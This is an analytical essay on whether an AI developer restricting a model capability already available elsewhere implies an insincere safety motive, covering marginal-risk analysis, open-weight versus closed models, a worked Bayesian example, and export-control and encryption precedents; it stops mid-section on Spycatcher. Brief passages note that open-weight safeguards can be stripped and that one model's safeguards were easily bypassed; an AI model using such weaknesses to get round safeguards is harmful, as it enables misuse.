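# Does restricting an AI capability that is already available elsewhere show that the safety motive is insincere?

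## What is the test, and what does "marginal risk" mean?

AI developers sometimes keep a new model from the public, or give it only to customers they have checked, and cite safety as the reason. Critics use the availability test to question that reason. They look for the same capability in a rival's product or in a model that anyone can download, and if they find it, they conclude that safety is probably not why the developer restricted its model. Suppose a company sells a model that finds flaws in software, but only to approved firms, because criminals could misuse it. A researcher gives the same code to a free model, which finds the same flaws. A critic would then argue that criminals already have what they need, so the company must want something else, perhaps a higher price or publicity.

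Fortune (2026) reported both parts of this argument in its coverage of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that the US developer Anthropic had released only to a limited circle. Some analysts dismissed such releases as marketing. Analysts also pointed out that public models could already carry out sophisticated attacks, sometimes in minutes, but they meant this as a warning that AI-driven hacking was already dangerous, with or without the new model. The fact that a capability is available elsewhere can be used to support a charge of hype or a call for more caution, but either conclusion needs further argument.

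### Closed models, open-weight models and the forms of restriction

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself, and people use the model through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, run the model and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to unconditional releases of weights, data and code. The first four levels count as closed.

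How much a developer can restrict a model after release depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and tighten its filters for everybody at once. It can do none of this with an open-weight model. Copies stay in circulation even if the original page disappears, and people with some skill can remove the refusals and filters that limit misuse. By the same report's estimate, the leading closed models were less than one year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. That is an average over general tests, and a particular dangerous skill may spread faster or slower, but the short gap explains why critics can so often compare a restricted model with an available one.

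Restrictions come in three forms. The bluntest is to withhold the model. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared a flood of fake news, spam and impersonation scams. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some AI researchers thought the decision was a wise precaution and others dismissed it. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) judged the fears well founded.

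A developer can also limit a model to vetted users. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies the identity of people doing higher-risk security work and offers an invitation-only track for those who need a more permissive model. OpenAI later mentioned thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests.

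A developer can also give everyone access but block some uses. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how Anthropic does this with its public model Claude Fable 5. When a filter flags a request as risky, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

A developer can combine these forms or move through them in turn. The Chinese company Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and finally published the weights, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote. This sort of restriction amounts to a delay, and the question is whether the delay did any good.

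Developers may restrict a capability for several overlapping reasons. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists reasons for keeping parts of a system closed, including that nobody can monitor a model with downloadable weights and that the developer can no longer intervene or revoke access. These reasons concern both safety and control. Developers may also have commercial reasons, since keeping a system closed lets them collect feedback and usage logs that help improve the product, and limited access attracts press coverage.

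The Fable 5 filters show how hard it can be to tell a safety motive from a commercial one. They also caught attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and at first they downgraded those requests without telling the user. AI researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open-source research and concentrating power, and Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard. The same filter protects a company's lead over its rivals and may also keep a dangerous ability from turning up in a copy that has no safeguards.

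### Marginal risk

The idea under the availability test is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it for open-weight models as the extent to which these models raise the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. As a subtraction:

marginal risk of a release = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

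People forget the second term. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of dangerous pathogens. Language models can produce accurate information about them, which will alarm a researcher who looks only at the model's answers. But the same information is on the internet, so the model may add very little risk.

Absolute risk is the total harm to expect, whatever its source. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. But the total still matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so the increase should be expressed in absolute numbers.

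Marginal risk depends heavily on what "without it" includes. GovAI lists several baselines, including human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups them into a "pre-AI" baseline, with no modern AI systems, and a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. The availability test always uses a post-AI baseline, because it compares the restricted model with rivals' currently available models.

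That choice can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, each looks tolerable compared with its predecessor, but the total risk grows by about 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad risk management for a developer to approve each open-weight release by comparing it with the last. A critic who applies the availability test to one restriction at a time has the same problem.

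### The six steps, worked for software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues turned the definition into a six-step procedure, adapted from how computer-security specialists model threats. One of the two cases they worked through was automated vulnerability detection, or using machines to find flaws in software.

The analyst first defines the threat, meaning what the misuse is, who would commit it and with what resources. Here the misuse is finding flaws to exploit, and those who might do it range from lone hackers and small groups to states. A state already has tools and staff that a lone hacker lacks, so the same model adds a different amount to what each can do.

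The next step is to assess the risk that exists without open-weight models, which was already considerable. Free tools for finding flaws automatically had been available for years, and sophisticated attackers used them. Attackers also have a standing advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders must deal with every flaw.

The analyst then considers the existing defences against that risk. Organisations layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything. They run the same search tools on their own software and repair what they find, and some pay outsiders who report flaws.

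Only now does the analyst ask for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open-weight models for this purpose. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether those ran on open-weight models. Nor did closed models offer an obviously safer alternative. Their developers can monitor use, but a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from the owner of the software or from an intruder, and sorting one from the other is a hard problem in itself. (The same difficulty besets any developer that tries to restrict by filter, and it is one reason to check who the users are instead.)

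Another part of the test is how easy it is to defend against any new risk. Defenders can use the models too, and had begun to. Researchers had used language models to extend the reach of a popular tool for testing software, and Google had built them into its malware-detection platform. Defenders also have better access than attackers to the systems they protect.

The last step is to write down the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best search tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

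On that basis they judged the marginal risk low. They applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent and judged the marginal risk considerable, because open-weight image models let non-experts target specific people and had already done clear harm. The procedure can therefore lead to either conclusion. The cyber judgment dates from February 2024, and its final assumption is the one most challenged since then. The Decoder credits Mythos Preview with finding thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

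Kapoor and colleagues developed this approach to judge how much risk an open release adds when closed models and search engines already exist. The availability test applies it to restrictions, to judge how much harm restricting a model prevents when other models, some of them open-weight, are already available. That harm is again found by subtraction, as the expected harm if everyone had the model minus the expected harm with the restriction in place. Suppose everyone inclined to misuse the model has a match for it, meaning another model or tool that does the same task about as well for the same kind of user under comparable conditions. Then the two expected harms are nearly equal, and the restriction prevents almost nothing.

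The six steps estimate risk and do not address anyone's motives. Kapoor and colleagues warned that the steps are not a complete guide to release decisions, because they provide no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or to account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Critics who apply the availability test also tend to skip to the fourth step, comparing capabilities, without considering who the attackers are or how well defenders could respond.

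### What the evidence showed in 2024, and since

The US government studied the same question shortly afterwards, in response to an executive order of October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. The last condition is close to the availability test. NTIA included it because nobody can recall weights once they are released, so a restriction works best on models that people cannot yet download.

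NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It noted that most research covered existing releases, so evidence justifying a restriction might come only after a dangerous model had been released. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, including on the lag between a capability's appearance in closed models and in open ones. It also cautioned that marginal analysis does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

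Two years later the methods are better, but the conclusion has barely changed. One of the more careful attempts, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), compared the company's gpt-oss with open and closed rivals before its release. It found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing the frontier. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but they report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with those alternatives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimating how a release changes risk downstream is complex and depends on context, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists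 the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. There is usually too little evidence, then, to call a restriction either pointless or vital.

### Three claims that the test runs together

Someone who finds that a restricted capability is available elsewhere may claim that the restriction does no good, that it is unjustified on balance, or that the developer's stated reason is insincere. People move from one claim to another in a single sentence, but each claim needs different evidence.

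A restriction does no good if it prevents little or no harm, and that can be true even when the developer is entirely honest about its motive. Suppose a company finds in testing that its model can locate serious software flaws, so it limits access to vetted security firms. The same week, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that finds them just as well. The restriction now keeps nothing from anyone who can run the free model, but the company still acted for safety, based on what it knew. A matching model elsewhere also doesn't always make a restriction useless. GovAI points out that accidents, such as a model giving harmful health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users, so a company that drops its precautions because others have dropped theirs probably does add risk.

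Whether a restriction is justified on balance also depends on how much it burdens legitimate users. A filter on questions about software flaws might stop a few attackers and turn away far more people trying to repair their own code. The filter could then be unjustified even though it prevents some harm, and a developer that cares only about safety could still adopt it by overestimating the threat from attackers. Conversely, a restriction that prevents no harm may inconvenience hardly anyone, in which case there is little to object to.

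Insincerity is a claim about what the developer believed and wanted, so it can be true even when the restriction works. For example, a company might hold back a model so it can charge a few large customers more, while telling reporters that it is protecting the public. If no rival has anything close, attackers go without the model whatever the company's motive. A critic who applied the availability test would find no match elsewhere, and so would have no objection even though the company was insincere.

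## Why would availability elsewhere say anything about a developer's motive?

Insincerity depends on what people at one company believed and wanted, while a match is a fact about some other company's product. Critics who reason from a rival's product to a developer's motive rely on assumptions that they seldom write out. In full, the argument runs:

1. A restriction prevents harm only if people cannot get the capability some other way.
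2. People can get it some other way.
3. The developer knows this, and so knows that its restriction is useless.
4. A developer moved by safety would not bear the cost of a useless restriction.

Therefore safety is not the developer's motive.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion. But a restriction can still be useful when a match exists, for instance if the alternative takes more skill to use, and confirming a match takes careful testing. Even a critic who shows that a match exists and makes the restriction useless still has to show what the developer knew and what a developer that cared about safety would have done about it.

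### What the developer believed on the day

A developer's motive should be judged by what it believed when it made the decision. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that such capabilities would soon spread to others (quoted in Romero, 2026, *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*). It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the aim was to repair flaws before comparable models reached the public. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. By that date at the latest, Anthropic knew of a near match.

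Critics dispute whether a comparable model already existed in April. But a comparable model that appeared in September is no evidence of bad faith in April, because Anthropic had said that it expected others to catch up, and a head start is useful only if they do. Once attackers have a comparable model, though, the head start is over, and a developer that keeps the restriction needs a new reason for it.

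A developer can also know that another model offers the same capability without believing that its own restriction is useless. Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3's safeguards were far easier to get around than Claude's, and they judged that its release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. A developer that shares this view might conclude that a second poorly guarded model would make things worse. That could be mistaken, since an attacker may need only one, but the developer may still be honest about its reason for the restriction.

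A developer will often be unsure what its rivals' models can do. It can spend weeks testing its own model with its best staff, but it can test a rival's model only from outside, and only after its release. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one is plausible.

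Under that kind of uncertainty, it can make sense to keep a restriction that is probably useless. For illustration, suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival already offers an equivalent capability. If no rival does, the restriction prevents 100 units of harm; otherwise it prevents none. Either way, the developer loses 10 units through lost sales and annoyed customers. On average the restriction prevents 30 units of harm, which outweighs the loss of 10, so a cautious developer keeps it. Lifting it would make sense only if the developer were more than 90% sure that a rival offered an equivalent.

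When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, similarly told Axios that it was being deliberately more conservative at launch and that the filters might catch some legitimate scientific and security work as a result (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Not knowing whether rivals offer the same capability becomes a weaker excuse over time, because a developer can test a rival's model once it is on sale or free to download. A company that restricts a model because it is dangerous, but never checks whether others offer the same thing, is harder to defend than one that checked and got the answer wrong. Critics can fairly ask a developer what comparisons it ran, and when.

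### Would a developer that cared about safety keep a useless restriction?

The argument also works only if the restriction has some downside for the developer. Without one, a company may keep a pointless restriction because nobody gets round to removing it, which would reveal very little about what the company wants.

Anthropic says its restrictions are expensive. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, and that it probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Amodei listed this among nine decisions that had cost the company commercially but made AI safer, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Romero had made a similar point in April, arguing that a company giving up so much money must have a good reason. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new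 frontier models, and Amodei again spoke of costly delays, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Anthropic also announced in November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and a critic objected in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. (The same critic accepted that something had probably moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.)

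Even proof that a developer gave up revenue shows only that it had a strong reason, which could be safety or a larger profit later. If the developer knows that a restriction is useless, giving up more revenue makes a safety motive harder to believe. Anthropic's evidence that it gave up revenue therefore supports a safety motive only for the period when it could reasonably think the restriction was doing some good.

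One reason a developer might knowingly keep a restriction that prevents no harm is fear of blame. If an attacker who would have used a rival's model uses the developer's instead, the harm is the same, but the developer gets the bad publicity. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share filing warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even one its own models had not caused, could bring reputational damage, a public backlash and sweeping regulation. An incident involving its own model would presumably be worse for the company. A company driven by this fear will restrict the uses most likely to embarrass it, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Its motive is partly self-protection, but it does want to avoid a real harm.

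A developer may also keep the restriction as a matter of conscience. A pharmacist who refuses to sell poison to a man who means to use it on his wife has no reason to change her mind because the shop across the road will sell it. She may not save the wife, but she doesn't want to take part in the killing. Some people inside AI companies will feel the same way about their own model. The premise that a safety-minded developer would drop a useless restriction assumes that the developer cares only about the total amount of harm, but many decent people also care whether they contribute to it.

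A developer may also be following a rule that takes no account of rivals. If its safety policy measures risk against a pre-AI baseline, it keeps a restriction until its own safeguards are good enough, even if a rival already offers the same capability. Penn gave this kind of reason for the June release, telling Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails. She did not cite competitors having caught up. A critic can reasonably say that such a rule is badly designed, since it may burden users for no benefit, but following it doesn't make the developer insincere.

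Habit can have a similar effect. Someone has to propose removing a safeguard and someone has to approve it, and both will look foolish if an attack follows. Leaving it in place is easier for everyone at the company, so a restriction can remain after the reason for it is gone, even if nobody decided to keep it.

Sometimes a developer isn't free to choose who gets access. Anthropic planned to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos, but the White House rejected the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. After that, the government was partly responsible for the limited access, so a critic could not infer Anthropic's motive from it.

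### Mixed motives

Evidence that a developer gained something other than safety from a restriction doesn't show that safety played no part, because people in a company can support the same restriction for different reasons. A security team may ask for it because they fear attacks, and the sales team may agree because scarcity helps sell a premium product.

Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he argued that fear is an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few trusted hands, but conceded that some of the justification was real and that there would be legitimate safety concerns. If both are true, calling the motive simply "sincere" or "insincere" will mislead.

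A more useful question is what the developer would have done if one of its reasons, safety or commercial gain, had been missing. If it would have restricted the model even with nothing to gain commercially, safety alone was enough. If it would have restricted a harmless model anyway, safety made no difference to the decision. In between are cases where neither reason was enough alone but the two together were. Outsiders can rarely observe directly what the developer would have done, but they can say which of these cases they are alleging.

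Critics should also judge each restriction on a model separately. Fable 5's filters cover some cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation requests, and whether other models are equally good at hacking has no bearing on why Anthropic blocks distillation. Anthropic also limited the model's help with developing frontier AI. In a passage of its technical documentation reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, the company said it did so because recent models can speed up their own development, and noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. The limit therefore had a safety purpose and also hindered rivals. Anthropic at first hid this limit, though not the distillation filter, from users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ended the secrecy after the protests. Critics could fairly object to the secrecy whatever the motive behind the limit.

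A developer can also be wrong about its own motives. People who would profit from a restriction may find the safety case for it more convincing than they otherwise would. They would then sincerely believe what they say, but they would believe it because of the money.

### How much evidence is a match?

Since the premises hold only some of the time, it is better to treat restricting a capability that is available elsewhere as evidence that makes some explanations more likely and others less likely. The strength of that evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true divided by the chance of seeing it if another is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged, while a ratio of 4 multiplies the odds of the first against the second by four.

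The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer restricts its models mainly for safety, a 20% chance that it wants exclusive control (keeping a valuable ability to itself and its chosen customers), and a 20% chance that it has some other commercial reason, such as publicity. The observer then learns that the developer has restricted a capability that is already available elsewhere.

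The observer estimates how often each kind of developer would restrict a capability that is already available elsewhere. A safety-minded developer usually wouldn't, but it might be cautious, bound by its own rules, or unaware of the alternatives, so the observer puts the chance at 0.2. The observer gives 0.1 for a developer seeking control and 0.4 for one with another commercial reason. The likelihood ratio of safety to the other commercial reason is 0.2 / 0.4, or one half, so the restriction halves the odds of safety against that reason.

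The observer multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, which gives 0.12 for safety, 0.02 for control and 0.08 for other commercial reasons. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.22, gives new probabilities of about 55%, 9% and 36%. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with a higher chance for control.

| Main motive | Probability before | Chance of restricting despite a match | Probability after | Chance, if control still pays | Probability after |
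|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60% | 0.2 | 55% | 0.2 | 40% |
| Exclusive control | 20% | 0.1 | 9% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Other commercial reasons | 20% | 0.4 | 36% | 0.4 | 27% |

In the first calculation, the probability that the motive was safety falls only slightly, from 60% to 55%. The probability of other commercial reasons rises a great deal, and the probability that the developer wanted exclusive control falls by more than half. A critic who took the match as proof that the developer wanted exclusive control would have updated in the wrong direction.

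The four-premise argument assumes a zero chance that a safety-motivated developer would restrict a capability already available elsewhere, so one such restriction rules out a safety motive. The first calculation put that chance at 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged, a chance of 0.1 would leave the probability of a safety motive at about 38%, and a chance of 0.4 would raise it to about 71%, higher than before the restriction. The restriction makes a safety motive more likely whenever the chance is above 0.25, the average for the two other motives. Most of the disagreement between a developer and its critics is about this chance, which depends on the circumstances of the decision. It should be low for a company that tested a rival's model last month and found it just as capable, and much higher for a company that had no way of knowing.

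Restricting two capabilities that are available elsewhere is stronger evidence about a developer's motive than restricting one, if the two decisions are independent. In the first calculation, the second restriction lowers the probability that the motive was safety to about 41% and raises the probability of other commercial reasons to about 55%. But decisions at one company are seldom independent. If a single rigid policy produced both restrictions, the second adds little evidence.

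### Why a match also weakens the control explanation

The chance for control is low in the first calculation because, when a developer withholds something that rivals sell, the customers it turns away go to a rival. The developer loses their money and gains no hold over them. Altman compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to the customers it picks, a scheme that works only if nobody else sells shelters.

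Some critics argue both that free models can do whatever a restricted model does and that the developer restricts its model to monopolise the ability. Each claim might be true of some developer, but the stronger the evidence that the ability is freely available, the less sense it makes to try to monopolise it. Critics could reply that the developer wrongly believes only its model has the ability. That is possible, but then they can't also accuse the developer of knowingly keeping a useless restriction.

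Control can still be profitable in some markets, which is why the table includes a second calculation. Customers with long contracts or systems built around one supplier may be unable to switch easily, so the developer can charge them more for a withheld feature even though a rival sells the same thing. Rivals may also restrict their models, leaving turned-away customers with nowhere to go. If the match is the same but the observer's view of the market changes, so that the chance of restricting for control is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the results are 40% for safety, 33% for control and 27% for other commercial reasons.

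The two ways a developer can profit from control affect safety differently. Locking in customers doesn't stop an attacker, who can use a rival's product. But if the rivals restrict their models too, attackers may be shut out everywhere, and each developer's restriction helps keep them out. A safety-minded developer then has much more reason to restrict. If the probability that it restricts also rises to 0.5, the probabilities of the motives become roughly 63% for safety, 21% for control and 17% for the rest. So a critic who explains a restriction by pointing out that the whole industry restricts also strengthens the developer's safety argument. If an open-weight model matches the capability, there is neither shared protection nor shared market power, because anyone can download it.

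The test doesn't help in the cases that most worry critics of concentrated power, where only one developer has the capability. A developer moved by safety and one that wants control both have strong reasons to restrict it. If each has a 0.9 chance of doing so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds between the two motives stay at three to one in this example.

### Publicity, scarce computing power, copying and liability

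The example puts several commercial reasons together under one figure, but they lead to different kinds of restriction, and a match affects them differently.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bluntly attributes such announcements to publicity. He argues that for seven years AI companies have repeatedly scared people, enjoyed the press coverage and eventually released the model. If he is right, we would expect announcements to be more alarming than the test results justify, and the model to be released once the attention fades. A developer that wants publicity needs its model to look unique on the day of the announcement, so a rival model with the same capability would spoil the story if reporters already knew about it, but not if it was obscure.

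But a developer that stages a release out of honest worry will also announce the danger, wait and then release the model. OpenAI held GPT-2 back before releasing it, and Romero remains unsure whether that was a gimmick, though he leans towards thinking that OpenAI was truly worried. Understanding AI concludes that the worry turned out to be overblown, but this does not settle whether it was sincere.

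Scarce computing power is a more mundane explanation. A company may lack the chips to serve a large model to everybody, and The Decoder reported that Trump administration officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. A company in that position would limit how many people use the model and how much, whatever they use it for, until it got more chips. It would keep those limits even if a competitor offered the same capability, because it would still be short of chips. But Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same underlying model, Axios reported, and Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with certain subjects filtered. Capacity may help explain the limited release in April, but it is a poor explanation for singling out subjects such as biology or hacking.

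Developers that fear copying restrict who can use their models and limit suspicious patterns of use. AIChief's *Anthropic's Mythos* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have worked together to identify and block firms that distil their models. It also notes that selective release helps these companies set their products for large businesses apart. A developer worried about copying would guard its models' most advanced abilities, whether or not they were dangerous. Once rivals have matched one ability, the developer has less reason to hide it from them, though it may still want to protect the rest of the model.

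Of the reasons to restrict a capability, liability depends least on whether the capability is available elsewhere. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that it could be sued over harm caused by its models. A person harmed with the help of a company's model will sue that company, and arguing that the attacker could have used another model may not be much of a defence. A developer worried about lawsuits would check identities, keep records, write strict terms of use, and restrict the uses most likely to end in court, whether or not a rival offered the same capability.

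## How have export-control rules and courts judged restrictions on things already available?

Lawyers dealt with this problem long before AI developers did. When a government bans the export of a machine or the publication of a book, and the people affected argue that anyone can get the same thing abroad, an official or a judge has to decide whether the ban should stand. These decisions come with written criteria and reasons, so they show how people have defined "already available" when the definition affected the outcome, and what they thought availability implied.

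### Foreign availability

American firms need a licence to sell certain goods, software and technology abroad. A firm that loses a sale this way may complain that the customer simply bought the same thing from a foreign competitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the US export regulations, give firms a formal way to make that complaint. The Bureau, an agency of the Commerce Department, must find that the item meets four criteria:

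- **Available in fact.** The country in question makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- **Foreign source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For countries that the regulations class as "controlled", such as Russia and China, this means enough to meet their military needs.
- **Comparable quality.** The item resembles the American one in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, and in anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

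The Bureau accepts evidence such as sales receipts, shipping documents, eyewitness reports, a sample of the foreign item and a written comparison by an independent laboratory. One piece of evidence is seldom enough to meet a criterion, and the Bureau also uses information from intelligence agencies and the Defense Department.

If the Secretary of Commerce finds foreign availability, the government usually removes the licence requirement or approves the particular sale it had refused. Approval of a sale covers only the items, countries and quantities in the application, and the Secretary will refuse approval if that sale would itself defeat the control.

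The President can keep a control despite foreign availability if lifting it would harm national security. The control can then stay for six months, with a possible extension of up to twelve more, and during that time the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to end the supply. If the talks fail, the control must be lifted. American law allows a currently ineffective control for a limited time if the government is trying to make it effective again.

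A finding of foreign availability means only that the control has stopped working. This procedure doesn't require anyone to ask whether the officials who imposed the control were honest about their reasons.

The procedure applies to controls imposed for national security, so officials can still restrict the same item for foreign policy reasons. Its text is also out of date. In June 2026 its list of controlled countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have been American allies for two decades. Part 768 is more useful as a careful definition of a match than as evidence that the United States readily lifts its controls.

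### The dispute over encryption

In the 1990s American exporters used the same argument about encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government restricted exports of strong encryption so it could keep reading foreign communications. Its rules could look absurd. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that a diskette containing the same programs needed a licence.

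Exporters said that foreign customers could already get strong encryption elsewhere. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study carried out for Congress, the law required officials to consider foreign availability for goods with both civilian and military uses, which the Commerce Department licensed. But strong encryption was on the munitions list, which the State Department handled, and officials could choose whether to consider foreign availability for items on that list.

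The Council also examined whether the controls worked. Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a company that had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996 and judged the foreign ones about as good as the American ones. Supporters replied that few people abroad actually used encryption and that American products dominated the market.

The Council thought both sides were partly right. Very few foreign firms sold encryption built into ordinary software, and American firms were far better at marketing and distribution, so the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. But the controls could not affect major powers, which made their own encryption, and probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software from the internet. It was also unclear whether the controls explained why so few foreigners used encryption, since few Americans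 used it either.

This finding is more careful than either side wanted, since a product can be available to anyone who looks for it and still be rare among people who would use it only if it came with their office software. The same may be true of AI models. A determined attacker can use a free model that takes some skill to set up instead of a restricted one, but someone acting on impulse is much less likely to do so.

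The Council also identified a second purpose of the controls: letting the government monitor and influence commercial encryption. Every firm that wanted to export had to show officials what its product could do. Foreign competition did not remove that benefit, so officials had a reason to keep the controls even if the controls no longer delayed anyone. A critic who suspected a hidden motive because the controls were failing to keep encryption from foreigners would have been partly right, although the Council learned of this second purpose largely by talking to senior officials.

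Some more suspicious observers argued that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, must be able to break any encryption that the government let firms export, because otherwise the government would have blocked it. The Council pointed out that, by this reasoning, officials and firms could never agree on an acceptable level of encryption. An AI developer faces a similar problem when critics take a model's eventual release as proof that restricting it was a publicity stunt.

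The Council still recommended changing the policy to promote widespread use of cryptography while respecting the legitimate needs of police and intelligence agencies. Tech Monitor reported that the Council found the export controls were damaging the American information technology industry and said the government should relax them as quickly as possible. The Council therefore thought the controls were unjustified on balance, but it did not conclude that they were useless or that officials had lied about them.

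In November 1996 President Clinton ordered such encryption products moved to the Commerce Department's list, where foreign availability normally counts. But Part 768 excludes the transferred items from its mandatory reviews of foreign availability. These products were therefore exempt from the test both before and after the move, although exporters had argued foreign availability most strongly for encryption.

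### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration applied the idea to AI models in January 2025, in its AI Diffusion export rule. The rule mainly concerned advanced chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also used it to control the weights of certain advanced closed models for the first time. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send weights trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations anywhere in the world, and the Bureau would normally refuse one.

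The rule left open-weight models uncontrolled. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow*, the rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise as developers published stronger models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most advanced published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, but one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would. If another company then published a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶, both closed models would be exempt.

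Unlike a firm using Part 768, a developer would not have had to prove foreign availability and wait for an official to agree. It could have compared its model's training operations with those of the largest published model, or asked the Bureau to classify its model. This was more convenient, but the number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to a particular skill such as finding software flaws. A closed model could have been unusually good at hacking and still been exempt because somebody had published a larger model that was mediocre at it.

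Exporters would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on American companies and damage to relations with other countries. Its decision was not a judgment on the exemption for models that others had already matched, and nobody found out how well that exemption would have worked.

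### *Spycatcher*

Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, wrote a memoir called *Spycatcher*, alleging that MI5 had burgled embassies and plotted against a Labour government. In June 1986 the *Observer* and the *Guardian* reported some of these allegations. The government went to court, and the judges ordered the newspapers to publish nothing more from Wright until a full trial, except for certain material that earlier books and a television programme had already made public.

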